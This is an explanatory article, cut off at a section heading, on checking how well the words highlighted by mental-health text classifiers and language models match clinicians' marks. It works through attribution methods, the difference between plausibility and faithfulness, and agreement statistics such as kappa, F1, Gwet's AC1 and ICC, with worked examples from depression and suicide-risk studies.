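# Checking machine highlights against clinicians' judgement in mental-health text models

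## What a highlight is and what clinicians are asked to judge

Text classifiers for mental health take input such as a social media post, an interview transcript or a crisis-line chat, and output a label or probability for categories like depression or high suicide risk. Developers often attach an explanation, either words highlighted in the text or a few sentences of written reasoning. Researchers then check these explanations against the judgement of people with clinical training. The meaning of a good result depends on how the explanation was produced and what the clinician had to decide.

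Take an invented post, to which a classifier gives a 0.90 probability of depression:

> Third week of barely sleeping. Called in sick again, getting to the shower felt like too much. My sister keeps texting and I just watch the screen light up. Depressing, because this used to be my favourite time of year.

The software underlines "sleeping", "sick" and "Depressing". A psychologist reads the same post without seeing the software's output and marks "barely sleeping", "getting to the shower felt like too much", "just watch the screen light up" and "used to be my favourite time of year". The psychologist sees these as signs of disturbed sleep, low energy, withdrawal from other people and loss of pleasure.

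All of these are highlights, which are words or passages of the input text that a model or a person marks as supporting a prediction or label. The psychologist's highlights are called reference highlights when someone scores the model's highlights against them. In this example, the two sets share one word, "sleeping".

### How software picks the words

A classifier normally outputs only a probability. The highlights usually come from an attribution method, a procedure that scores each input word for its contribution to the model's output. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists several families of these methods, including LIME, Shapley methods (the basis of SHAP) and attention weights. Scores become highlights only when a developer sets a cut-off, such as the top three words. With a cut-off of ten, the same scores would give a different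 explanation and a different overlap with the psychologist's choices.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), estimates each word's influence on the classifier by deleting words from the post. The program makes many copies of the post with random words missing, runs each copy through the classifier and records the new probability. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, with one weight per word, and counts the copies closest to the original most heavily. If copies without "Depressing" nearly always score low, that word gets a large positive weight. Weights can also be negative. In an illustration by Ribeiro and colleagues, "no fatigue" counts against a prediction of flu, while sneezing and headache count towards it. The linear model describes the classifier only for texts close to this post, and even there it may be inaccurate if the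 effect of one word depends on others.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduces SHAP, which handles combinations of words by dividing the prediction among them. It uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among the players. Suppose only "Depressing" and "sleeping" can be removed from the post. The classifier gives 0.20 with neither word, 0.70 with "Depressing" alone, 0.30 with "sleeping" alone, and 0.90 with both. If "Depressing" is added first, it contributes 0.50, and "sleeping" then contributes 0.20. In the other order, "sleeping" contributes 0.10 and "Depressing" contributes 0.60. SHAP averages the two orders, giving 0.55 to "Depressing" and 0.15 to "sleeping". These sum to 0.70, the difference between 0.20 and 0.90.

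Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive scoring method has this summing property, gives absent words a score of zero, and never lowers a word's score when the model changes so that the word contributes more. A 40-word post has about 1.1 trillion subsets of words, so the software has to approximate the scores. Common shortcuts treat the words as independent of one another, even though words in a sentence are related.

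Many language networks compute attention weights for each input, which set how much each word counts in the next stage of processing. The largest weights can be printed as highlights. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain the predictions of recurrent networks, an older design that takes in text word by word. They compared the weights with importance scores based on gradients, which measure how much the output moves when an input changes slightly. The mean rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across their datasets. For one negative film review, they also built an alternative set of weights that moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

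Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. According to *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022), they found that such artificial weights perform less reliably than the weights a network learns, so the earlier result had not ruled out attention as a clue to what a prediction depended on. But their finding does not show that the prediction depended on the word with the largest weight. Researchers in this field use both kinds of method. In *Toward explainable AI (XAI) for mental health detection based on language behavior*, Kerz, Zanwar and colleagues (2023) applied LIME and an attention-based technique to classifiers for depression, anxiety and three other conditions.

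With a large language model, a much simpler option is to ask in the prompt for a label and then the words of the post that support it. The model generates this quotation as it does any other output, and the quotation need not reflect the computation behind the label. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, add that the model has no access to information about how it reached its prediction, and that asking for an explanation can change the prediction.

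Quoted evidence can still be informative. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, had four open-weight models label film reviews and news articles about forced labour and then quote their evidence. They masked the quoted words step by step and measured the model's preference for its original answer. Masking the quotations weakened that preference at least as much as masking the words that people had marked, especially in the first tenth of the text. It also had a larger effect than masking the words ranked highest by two attribution methods, which often gave high scores to formatting markers. This second comparison somewhat favours the quotations, because Brandl and Eberle ordered the quoted words by searching for those with the largest effect but used the attribution methods' own rankings.

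### Plausible, faithful, acceptable

Plausibility is how far an explanation matches what a person considers a good reason. Faithfulness is how far it reflects what the model used to reach its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that researchers often conflated the two, and researchers still do. Acceptability is whether a judge, after seeing an explanation, finds it relevant, reasonable or useful.

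The invented post shows how faithfulness and plausibility can differ. Suppose that deleting "sick" lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60. The highlight is then faithful, since the model used the word, but the psychologist would not count it as a reason, because people call in sick with a cold. If a language model instead labels the post and quotes "getting to the shower felt like too much", but deleting the whole passage does not change its output, that highlight is plausible but unfaithful.

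Acceptability can differ from both. The psychologist, shown only "barely sleeping", may well call it relevant, although it covers 2 of the 24 words in the reference highlights. A model that highlighted all 24 would match the psychologist perfectly, but a counsellor with a queue of chats might still find it useless because more than half of the 40-word post would be underlined.

An implausible highlight can be valuable because it can reveal a flaw in the classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on held-out messages. LIME highlighted "Posting", a word from the message header, as one of the reasons for a prediction. The word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the "Atheism" class. It has nothing to do with either topic, so the highlight showed that the classifier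 was untrustworthy despite its accuracy. Scoring the highlight by its agreement with human readers would have counted this as a failure of the explanation rather than the classifier.

Tests of faithfulness therefore examine the model's behaviour and do not use human judgement. Sun describes the two standard tests. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency measures whether those words alone are enough to preserve the prediction. Both tests are imperfect because a post with words missing is unlike the text the model was trained on, and that difference may itself change the output. Clinicians' judgement still cannot replace these tests because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who understood the model well enough to say whether an explanation was faithful would not need the explanation.

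### Why psychiatry wants explanations, and an objection

In *Explainable artificial intelligence for mental health through transparency and interpretability for understandability*, Joyce, Kormilitzin and colleagues (2023) argue that psychiatry needs understandable models more than most of medicine does. Symptoms, disorders and causes are related only probabilistically. Abnormal beliefs, for example, may indicate psychosis or depression, and a clinician reasons from such signs to the diagnosis that best explains them. If a model's output is to be part of this reasoning, the clinician has to be able to follow how the model's inputs relate to its outputs.

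Of 15 original studies published between 2018 and early 2022, on brain imaging, survey and physiological data, Joyce and colleagues credit only six with a full evaluation of how people might understand or use the explanations. They recommend treating an opaque model as exploratory and then building a transparent one from the features it identifies, rather than improving the highlights.

McCradden, Hui and Buchman (2022), in *Evidence, ethics and the promise of artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, go further and deny that explanations produced after the fact can give the reasons behind an individual prediction. Drawing on Ghassemi and colleagues, they say there is no reliable way to tell whether such an explanation concerns this patient or the model's general workings. They add that mistakes are harder to see in psychiatry. If software highlights the shoulder on an X-ray to explain a diagnosis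 of collapsed lung, a doctor spots the error at once, but if it gives "history of suicidality" as the explanation for a predicted suicide risk, nobody can verify that this history is what matters in the patient's present state.

The objection contains two claims, and they are not equally strong. A deletion test can at least partly show whether the model relied on a given word in a given post. But no test on the model will settle the clinical question of whether that word points to what is wrong with the writer. Clinicians can offer a judgement on that, though a post gives them only part of what they would want to know.

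### Marking blind or rating what the model produced

Studies collect clinicians' judgements in one of two ways. In the first, clinicians mark the text without seeing any model output, and the researchers then compute the overlap between these marks and the model's highlights. Bolegave and Bhattacharya (2025), in *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation*, had clinical psychologists and other licensed professionals mark 1,017 social media posts this way and assign each post to one or more of 12 symptom categories. The guidelines called for the shortest passages that still conveyed the complete expression of a symptom. If they had favoured whole sentences, the same annotators would have produced longer reference highlights, and every model's overlap would have changed.

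Bolegave and Bhattacharya then asked language models to explain the posts and counted how many of the marked passages appeared in each explanation. GPT-4.1, prompted without examples, scored 0.618. They call this measure "faithfulness", but it compares the explanation with the passages the experts marked, not with the model's computation, so in the terms used here it measures plausibility. It also doesn't penalize extra text, so a model that copied out the entire post would score 1.

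Reference highlights describe a text, not a person. *EviDial* (2026), a study of depression dialogues, states that its annotators judged textual evidence and gave no diagnoses, and that a lack of evidence for a symptom in a transcript does not mean the speaker lacks it. Highlights may also depend on an earlier decision. In the suicide-risk data used in *Bag of Tricks or Bag of Myths?* (2026), annotators first chose a risk level and then marked the words that supported it.

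In the second design, clinicians see the model's explanation and rate it. *DepressionAgent* (2026) had them score how relevant the extracted evidence was and how well the reasoning held together, and it describes part of its expert results as evidence of "perceived plausibility". This design lets clinicians credit a good reason they would not have thought to mark, and it works for written explanations, where there may be no marked words to compare. Its weakness is that clinicians start from the model's answer and can be swayed by it, unlike those who mark the text without seeing that answer. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite studies in which people found language models' explanations persuasive even when the prediction was wrong.

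### Who counts as an expert

Clinicians are asked to judge because a lay reader can be impressed by the wrong things. Herrewijnen and colleagues give the example of a medical explanation full of technical terms, which convinces a non-expert while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Sheu (2020) writes in *Illuminating the Black Box* that when a model predicts well from features with no clinical meaning, researchers and clinicians can use their expertise to judge whether to trust it.

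Studies in this field, however, use "expert" for three groups with very different experience. Practising clinicians, such as psychiatrists and licensed psychologists, assess patients as part of their work. Trainees do so under supervision and have seen fewer cases. Researchers with a psychology degree know the diagnostic criteria but may never have assessed a patient. Readers have to check a study's description of its annotators to find out which group took part. The difference matters most when the criteria alone do not settle a case, such as when distinguishing a passive wish to be dead from the beginnings of a plan.

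In *Beyond the Flag*, Krishnan, Ahn and Kim (2026) report more than most about how their data was labelled. Their dataset holds 516 posts from a suicide-support forum, with labels for risk level, not highlights. Kim, the main annotator, is a licensed psychiatrist who routinely assesses suicide risk and has more than ten years of experience since residency. Two psychiatrists from the same hospital department independently rated a sample of 20 posts, with no training round beforehand. Their ratings never differed from Kim's or from each other's by more than one level on the four-level scale. Kim alone labelled the other 496 posts, and also wrote the rating scale and the prompt that the study tests.

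## Measuring agreement: kappa, overlap scores and small samples

Comparing a clinician's highlights with a model's on the same text means counting words. Suppose that in a 40-word post the clinician marks 8 words, the model marks 10, and 5 of those words are the same. Then only the clinician marked 3 words, only the model marked 5, and neither marked the other 27.

Precision is the share of the model's words that the clinician also marked, here 5 of 10, or 0.50. Recall is the share of the clinician's words that the model also marked, here 5 of 8, or 0.63. Token F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 0.56. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of shared words divided by the number that either side marked, here 5 of 13, or 0.38. On any single post, F1 equals twice the IoU divided by one plus the IoU. An F1 of 0.56 in one paper and an IoU of 0.38 in another can therefore describe the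 same overlap.

These scores leave out the 27 words that neither side marked. Raw agreement includes them: the clinician and the model made the same choice on 32 of the 40 words, or 0.80. That figure flatters the model, because two people marking at random would also agree on most of the post. If one marked a random fifth of the words and the other a random quarter, they would both mark 5% of the words (0.20 × 0.25) and both skip 60% (0.80 × 0.75), and so agree on 65%. Cohen's kappa removes this expected agreement and rescales what is left, so that 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level:

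kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the 40-word post this is (0.80 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or 0.43.

Correcting for chance matters most when a model marks many words. In the invented post about sleeplessness and the shower, the psychologist marked 24 of 40 words. A model that highlighted all 40 would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.60 and a respectable F1 of 0.75. Its kappa would be 0, because marking everything gives no information about which words matter. The software actually marked "sleeping", "sick" and "Depressing", which gives an F1 of 0.07 and a kappa of −0.07, slightly worse than random marking.

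### The effect of unmarked text

Suppose the same marks appear in a 200-word post. The clinician marks 8 words, the model marks 10, and they share 5, but neither marks the other 187. Precision, recall, F1 and IoU do not change. Raw agreement rises to 0.96, chance agreement to 0.914, and kappa from 0.43 to 0.53. In a 2,000-word interview transcript, kappa would be 0.55, almost the same as F1.

The algebra is short. Let a be the number of words both sides marked, b and c the numbers that only one side marked, and d the number that neither marked. Then:

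F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

When d is very large, the terms that contain it far outweigh the others. The top of the second fraction becomes 2ad and the bottom becomes d(2a + b + c), so d cancels and leaves F1. Hripcsak and Rothschild pointed out this convergence in 2005, and Evans (2025), in *F-measure*, demonstrates it with a standard set of test data. With 227 joint positives, 81 disagreements and 192 joint negatives, F1 is 0.849 and kappa is 0.675. As Evans raised the number of joint negatives in steps of 200 to nearly 40,000, kappa rose towards 0.849.

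This happens because less overlap arises by chance in longer texts, so the correction for chance in kappa is smaller. In the 40-word post, random sets of 8 and 10 marked words would share 2 words on average, giving an F1 of 0.22. In the 200-word post, they would share 0.4 of a word, giving an F1 of 0.04. Kappa therefore adds little to F1 for short highlights in long transcripts but a lot for tweets, and kappas from the two kinds of text are not directly comparable.

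All this assumes that researchers count words. If they count passages, d has no definite value, because nobody can say how many passages the annotators could have marked but did not. *A clinical trials corpus annotated with UMLS entities* uses F1 between annotators for roughly this reason, while *An annotated corpus of clinical trial publications supporting schema-based relational information extraction* computes kappa over single words.

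In *Inter-rater agreement for the annotation of neurologic signs and symptoms* (Oommen, Howlett-Prieto and colleagues, 2023), a neurologist, a medical student and a pre-medical student marked symptoms in 15 clinical notes. Each line that two raters both left blank counted as one agreement. The notes had 1,822 lines and only 482 signs and symptoms, so much of the agreement came from blank lines. Human pairs averaged a kappa of 0.85 on the passages they marked, and pairs of a human and a neural network averaged 0.76. Without the human figure, a reader could not tell whether 0.76 reflected a weak model or a task on which trained people also differ.

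A further choice is how closely two passages must coincide to count as a match. Exact matching requires the same first and last word. Relaxed matching accepts any overlap. Alnazzawi, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Using text mining techniques to extract phenotypic information from the PhenoCHF corpus*, had two doctors mark hospital discharge summaries of patients with heart failure. On signs and symptoms, their F1 with each other was 0.69 under exact matching and 0.97 under relaxed matching. Much of the gap came from modifiers: one doctor marked "significant left atrial dilation" and the other "left atrial dilation". (Their figures for journal articles are harder to interpret. In two of four categories relaxed agreement is lower than exact agreement, which should be impossible if every exact match is also an overlap.)

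Relaxed matching rightly ignores the difference when two doctors mark the same symptom but disagree about including the word "significant". But it can give high scores to very poor highlights. If a model marked only "sleeping", "shower", "screen" and "favourite" in the invented post, its highlights would overlap with all four of the psychologist's passages. Its F1 would be 1.00 under relaxed matching, 0.29 word by word and 0 under exact matching. One highlight covering the whole post would also score 1.00 under relaxed matching. Overlap also doesn't guarantee that the clinician and the model mean the same thing. A clinician may mark "no longer want to die" as a sign of recovery while the model marks "want to die" as a sign of danger. Some studies ignore word positions and compare passages by similarity of meaning, using a measure such as BERTScore.

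### When nearly everything is negative

Kappa can be very low when nearly all items belong to one category, even if the raters hardly ever disagree. This well-known weakness is called the prevalence effect. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (Rizwan, Nabergoj and Demšar, 2026), a study of people who say on Twitter that they have ADHD or autism, provides a good example. To check the study's software, the first author, a computer scientist, coded 150 tweets for nine symptoms of depression. The language model Claude Opus 5.5 coded the same tweets from the same written codebook. No clinician took part, and the codes label whole tweets rather than highlighted passages, but kappa is calculated the same way.

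For anhedonia, the loss of interest or pleasure, agreement was 98% and kappa was −0.01. For depressed mood, agreement was 78% and kappa was 0.17. Rizwan and colleagues report how many tweets the human and the model each coded as positive, so we can calculate how many both coded as positive. For depressed mood, the human coded 33 tweets as positive and the model coded 12, a total of 45. They agreed on 117 of the 150 tweets (78%) and disagreed on 33. Each disagreement accounts for one of the 45 positives, so the remaining 12 come from 6 tweets that both coded as positive. For anhedonia, the two sides had 1 and 2 positives and disagreed on 3 tweets, so they had no positive tweets in common.

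| | Anhedonia: model yes | Anhedonia: model no | Depressed mood: model yes | Depressed mood: model no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human yes | 0 | 1 | 6 | 27 |
| Human no | 2 | 147 | 6 | 111 |

With so few positives for anhedonia, two raters working at random would agree on 98.02% of tweets. The observed agreement of 98.00% is slightly lower, so kappa is −0.01. The human marked one tweet positive and the model marked two others, and three tweets are too few to show whether the human and the model use incompatible criteria for anhedonia. If the human's one positive had been among the model's two, kappa would have been 0.66.

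The low kappa for depressed mood deserves more weight. The human found 33 cases and the model found 12, so kappa could not have passed 0.47 even if the human had also marked all 12. A low kappa does not show which rater is wrong, but Rizwan and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements across the nine symptoms to the human coding tweets for emotional tone, reactions to a film or show, or statements about someone else, all of which the codebook excludes. The first author then reviewed the 71 tweets on which the two sets of labels differed, siding with the model on 47, siding with the original human label on 17, and giving the other 7 a new label.

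Kappa can be well above zero even when a label is rare. Fatigue was also uncommon, but its kappa was 0.57. Humans marked 9 tweets as positive and the model marked 11, with 6 tweets in both sets.

Rizwan and colleagues also report prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). It replaces the chance term with 0.5, as if both raters used "yes" and "no" equally often, which reduces the formula to twice the raw agreement minus one. Anhedonia then scores 0.96 and depressed mood 0.56. These scores contain no information beyond the raw percentages, although they look more reasonable. A program that answered "no" to every tweet would agree with the human on depressed mood in 117 of 150 tweets, exactly as many as the language model did, and get the same 0.56. On anhedonia it would score 0.99, higher than the language model. Its kappa would be 0 in both cases, which surely describes it better.

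### Gwet's AC1 and the dispute over it

Gwet's AC1 is a more elaborate alternative, and the choice between it and kappa can change how reliable a dataset's labels look. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, present Safe-Psych, a benchmark that tests whether language models withhold a diagnosis when they have too little information. Two psychiatrists read 1,048 anonymized notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital and judged whether each contained enough information to diagnose the patient. They agreed on 90.4% of the notes. Kappa was 0.593, which Presacan and colleagues call moderate, and AC1 was 0.874, which they call high. They prefer AC1 as the more stable estimate because the psychiatrists agreed that 81% of the notes were sufficient and only 9% insufficient.

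AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. For kappa, chance agreement is what would result if both raters guessed on every item, each at their usual rate. Gwet instead assumes that raters are certain about some items and toss a fair coin on the others, so only the coin tosses can produce agreement by luck. Because the number of coin tosses is unknown, Gwet estimates it from how evenly the raters use the two categories, treating an even split as a possible sign of guessing. The resulting chance term is 2p(1 − p), where p is the average share of items that the two raters put in the first category. In Safe-Psych p is about 0.86, so chance agreement is about 0.76 for kappa but only 0.24 for AC1. This gap explains nearly all of the difference between the kappa of 0.593 and the AC1 of 0.874.

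This has some merit, because two psychiatrists who read a thousand notes are not guessing on all of them, and a chance term of 0.76 treats most of their agreement as luck. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports that Gwet blames kappa's odd behaviour on this term, whereas the chance term in AC1 can never exceed 0.5. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues, 2013) tested the two on real diagnoses. Nine raters, seven of them psychiatrists, interviewed 67 patients for personality disorders, in two interviews four to six weeks apart. In this study, which Gwet co-authored, AC1 was more stable than kappa and less sensitive to how common a disorder was.

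AC1's stability is useful only if it measures the right thing. Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that AC1's term for chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the rate at which two independent raters who use the categories equally often would *disagree*. As one category becomes rarer, chance agreement becomes more likely, so kappa falls if raw agreement stays the same, but AC1 rises. In one of their examples, two raters each call 90% of cases positive and never agree on a negative. They agree on 80% of cases, the lowest figure possible at those rates, yet kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could be useful with its own scale of interpretation, but they regard the pressure on researchers to switch to it as "whitewashing the deficits of binary assessment rules".

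Their objection is especially strong when the rare category is the one of interest, as it usually is with symptoms and highlights. For the tweets, AC1 is 0.98 for anhedonia, where the human and the model shared no cases, and 0.70 for depressed mood, where they shared 6 of 39. The simplest remedy is to publish the four counts or compute F1 separately for each category. For Safe-Psych, F1 is about 0.94 for the "sufficient" notes and about 0.65 for the "insufficient" ones. The benchmark is meant to test what models do with insufficient notes, and the psychiatrists' agreement on those was a good deal weaker than one would expect from the figure of 0.874.

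Words such as "moderate" usually come from a scale that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa in 1977. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* describes values of 0 or less as poor, those up to 0.20 as slight, up to 0.40 as fair, up to 0.60 as moderate, up to 0.80 as substantial, and anything higher as almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary but thought them useful as a guide. Other researchers use different cut-offs. Oommen and colleagues, for example, call a kappa between 0.80 and 0.90 "strong" and keep "near perfect" for values above 0.90. Applying the labels to other statistics adds to the inconsistency. For the same 150 tweets, agreement between the model's and the human's labels for depressed mood is slight by kappa, moderate by PABAK and substantial by AC1.

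Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025), in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, add that no agreement score translates directly into clinical usefulness, since a level that is high enough in one setting may be too low in another. For example, kappa could fall by the same amount whether a model misses one sign of fatigue in a research corpus or one suicide plan on a crisis line.

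### More raters and graded scales

Cohen's kappa in its basic form compares two raters on unordered categories. Cohen published a version for ordered categories in 1968, and Fleiss extended the approach to more than two raters in 1971 (Banerjee, 1999, *Beyond kappa*).

Fleiss' kappa compares raters in pairs. Say three clinicians sort ten posts into high and low risk. They agree unanimously on four high-risk and four low-risk posts, and split two to one on the other two, once for high risk and once for low. On a unanimous post all three pairs agree, and on a split post only one of the three does. Average agreement is (8 × 1 + 2 × 1/3) / 10, or 0.87. Half of the 30 votes are for high risk, so chance agreement is 0.50, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.73.

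Fleiss' kappa is based on agreement between pairs of annotators, so it can hide how rarely all of them agree. In *Analysis of risk factor domains in psychosis patient health records*, three annotators assigned topics such as mood or appearance to 1,654 sentences. Fleiss' kappa was 0.575, and all three chose identical topics for 671 sentences, or 41%. Most of the other sentences had partial agreement, since the annotators had no topic in common on only 35.

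Average agreement can also look acceptable when the humans agree with each other but the machine agrees poorly with them. Presacan and colleagues needed a language model to sort other models' answers into three actions: diagnosing, asking for more information or abstaining. Three of them sorted 149 answers by hand, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 on the final action. They then recalculated kappa with each candidate model as a fourth rater. It was 0.86 with GPT-5.4 and 0.52 with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which is still "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale. But three of the six pairs of raters were made up only of humans. If those pairs averaged 0.89, the three that included Llama would have averaged roughly 0.15. Llama's weakness was clearer when Presacan and colleagues scored each candidate directly against the humans' majority vote. Its F1, averaged over the three actions, was 0.33,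 against 0.84 for GPT-5.4.

Fleiss' kappa ignores any order among the categories and needs the same number of raters for every item. Where the order matters, as with levels of suicide risk, researchers use weighted kappa, which counts a near miss as less serious than a large one. With quadratic weights the penalty is the square of the distance, so on a four-level scale a gap of one level costs 1, two levels 4, and three levels 9:

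weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed penalty / average penalty expected by chance)

The chance penalty depends on how widely the items are spread over the scale. If two psychiatrists rate 20 posts and differ by one level on three of them, the average penalty is 0.15. If the posts lie evenly across two neighbouring levels, the chance penalty is 0.5 and weighted kappa is 0.70. If the posts cover the whole scale evenly, the chance penalty is 2.5 and the same three disagreements give a weighted kappa of 0.94.

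For numerical ratings, such as scoring an explanation's usefulness from 1 to 5, the usual statistic is the intraclass correlation (ICC). It is the share of the variance in ratings that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or error. Suppose the items account for a variance of 0.6, differences in raters' strictness for 0.2, and everything else for 0.2. The ICC for a single rater is then 0.6 / 1.0 = 0.60. If only the ranking of the explanations matters, the analyst can leave out strictness, which gives 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. If strictness is included but the study uses the average of three raters, the unwanted variance falls to a third, from 0.4 to about 0.13, and the ICC is 0.82.

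All three figures describe the same ratings, so Geijer and colleagues insist that authors report which version they used. Readers need to know whether the same raters scored every item, whether those raters represent a wider population of raters, whether the figure refers to one rater or to an average, and whether it measures absolute agreement or consistency. Geijer and colleagues also cite advice to use at least 30 varied items and three raters.

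The ICC of 0.60 depends on the explanations varying in quality. If they are all about equally good, the variance between items may be only 0.05, and the single-rater ICC falls to 0.11 with the same raters and the same error. This is the equivalent of the prevalence effect for numerical ratings, and it means clinicians can approve of nearly every explanation and still have a low ICC.

### How much twenty items can show

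Clinicians' time is expensive, so many agreement checks use a few dozen items or fewer. If two clinicians sort 20 posts into two equally common categories and agree on 18, observed agreement is 0.90, chance agreement is 0.50, and kappa is 0.80. A common approximation for kappa's standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n, divided by one minus the chance agreement, where p is the observed agreement and n is the number of items. Here that is 0.067 / 0.50, or 0.134. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 0.54 to 1.06, but kappa cannot exceed 1, so the upper end is set to 1. On the Landis and Koch scale, this interval runs from "moderate" to "almost perfect".

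With 200 posts and the same rate of agreement, kappa is still 0.80, but the interval narrows to between 0.72 and 0.88. Ten times as many posts narrow the interval only about threefold, because the error shrinks with the square root of the sample size.

An interval that extends above the highest possible value is also a sign that the approximation is breaking down. For 18 agreements out of 20, an exact binomial calculation gives an interval of 68% to 99% for the underlying rate of agreement. With chance agreement fixed at 0.50, the interval for kappa is 0.37 to 0.98. One post can change the estimate considerably, since kappa is 0.70 with 17 agreements and 0.90 with 19.

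For three or more raters, software can produce wrong confidence intervals for kappa. Gwet's *Large-Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that the usual variance formula for Fleiss' kappa, which packages such as SPSS have implemented, is not valid for confidence intervals. Geijer and colleagues recommend bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the rated items, allowing repeats, and measuring how much kappa varies between them.

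The width of a kappa's interval also depends on what is counted as one judgement. For *Deep learning for language understanding of mental health concepts* (Rojas-Barahona, Tseng and colleagues, 2018), two psychological therapists labelled 50 posts from a peer-support platform. Their kappas, with 95% intervals, were 0.92 ± 0.08 for the writer's situation, 0.90 ± 0.07 for emotions and 0.61 ± 0.09 for thinking errors such as catastrophising. By the approximation above, 50 yes-or-no judgements with a kappa of 0.61 would give about ± 0.22. The published interval is probably narrower because each post could carry many labels, each counted as a judgement. But judgements about the same post are not independent, and an interval that treats them as separate evidence will be too narrow. A word-by-word kappa from a handful of long transcripts has the same problem, because neighbouring words in a highlight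 are not independent either.

When the therapists disagreed over thinking errors, they typically had three or four in common, and one of them listed one or two more. The same pattern is likely to recur with highlights.

Krishnan and colleagues checked their four-level suicide-risk labels on only 20 posts, and this small sample is the check's main limitation. The three pairs of psychiatrists had quadratic-weighted kappas of 0.938, 0.957 and 0.938, and each pair differed on two or three posts. Three one-level differences in 20 posts give an average penalty of 0.15, so a kappa of 0.938 implies that the average penalty expected by chance was about 2.4, close to what an even spread of posts across the scale would give. Krishnan and colleagues deliberately favoured the ends of the scale when they collected the corpus, which helps explain this wide spread. Unweighted kappas would have been lower,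 at roughly 0.79 to 0.86 if the 20 posts had the same mix of levels as the full set. One more post, placed at the bottom of the scale by one psychiatrist and at the top by another, would have cut a weighted kappa of 0.938 to about 0.75.

Krishnan and colleagues warn that the interval around each kappa is wide and that the check has little power to reveal systematic differences on the rarer levels. They treat it as evidence that psychiatrists other than the author can follow the written scale, and "not an estimate of reliability over the full corpus". They are most concerned about the boundary between "Ideation", which covers passive thoughts of death without a plan, and "Behavior", which includes considering a method or having access to means. Every automated method they tested performed worst at this boundary, and the appropriate response also changes there from scheduled follow-up to prompt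 evaluation. Ideation accounts for 54 of the 516 posts, so a random sample of 20 would contain about two Ideation posts.

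## Depression tweets: LIME highlights against hand-marked phrases

*Explaining Models of Mental Health via Clinically Grounded Auxiliary Tasks* (Zirikly and Dredze, 2022) was one of the first studies to score a depression model's highlights, and its check was similarly small. Zirikly and Dredze compared the words that LIME ranked highest with the telling phrases one person had marked in 105 depressive tweets. A second person reviewed the marks on 25 of the tweets.

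Zirikly and Dredze asked whether highlights improve when a depression classifier is combined with classifiers for individual symptoms. They took the symptoms from the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that clinicians use to screen for depression and gauge its severity. Its nine questions cover lack of interest, low mood, sleep, energy, eating, low self-esteem, concentration, unusually slow or restless behaviour, and thoughts of self-harm. Clinicians already think in terms of these symptoms, so highlights for each symptom should be more meaningful to them than highlights for depression as a whole.

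### The tweets and the marks

The tweets came from D2S, a dataset that Yadav, Chauhan and colleagues (2020) describe in *Identifying Depressive Symptoms from Tweets*. Four native English speakers from various disciplines labelled 3,738 depressive tweets with PHQ-9 symptoms. Their average kappa was 0.83, and a psychiatrist settled ties. Some tweets were no longer on Twitter when Zirikly and Dredze collected the data, which left 2,132 depressive tweets and 5,698 others.

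The 105 tweets are a random sample of the depressive tweets in the test set. Of these, 46 are labelled for self-harm and 31 for low mood, but energy, concentration and activity have only one tweet each. The study therefore provides almost no evidence about highlights for those three symptoms.

The first annotator had experience in mental-health research and its overlap with computational linguistics. The second was a mental-health researcher with a degree in psychology. Zirikly and Dredze do not call either a clinician, although Milintsevich, Sirts and Dias (2024), in *Your Model Is Not Predicting Depression Well And That Is Why*, later call them mental health professionals.

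The second annotator could accept, modify or reject the first annotator's marks. They repeated this process on 25 tweets until the second annotator accepted 85% of the explanations, and the first then re-marked the remaining tweets alone. The 85% was a target rather than an agreement score, since the process could not end with a lower figure. The second annotator also saw the first one's marks before judging them, and accepting a sensible phrase is much easier than picking the same phrase independently. Without two independent sets of marks, nobody can calculate a kappa or an F1 between the annotators, or tell how well a second person would have scored on the test used for the models.

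One published example, which Zirikly and Dredze paraphrased for privacy, shows how much this could matter. The tweet's writer finds existence pointless, hurts all over, can't sleep and has stomach pain at every meal. A reviewer could reasonably accept both reference highlights, "existence is pointless" and "everything is hurting me". But someone marking the tweet blind might well have included "can't sleep anymore", since sleep problems are one of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms. Under the existing marks, a model gets no credit for highlighting "sleep".

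### Three classifiers and a list of ten words

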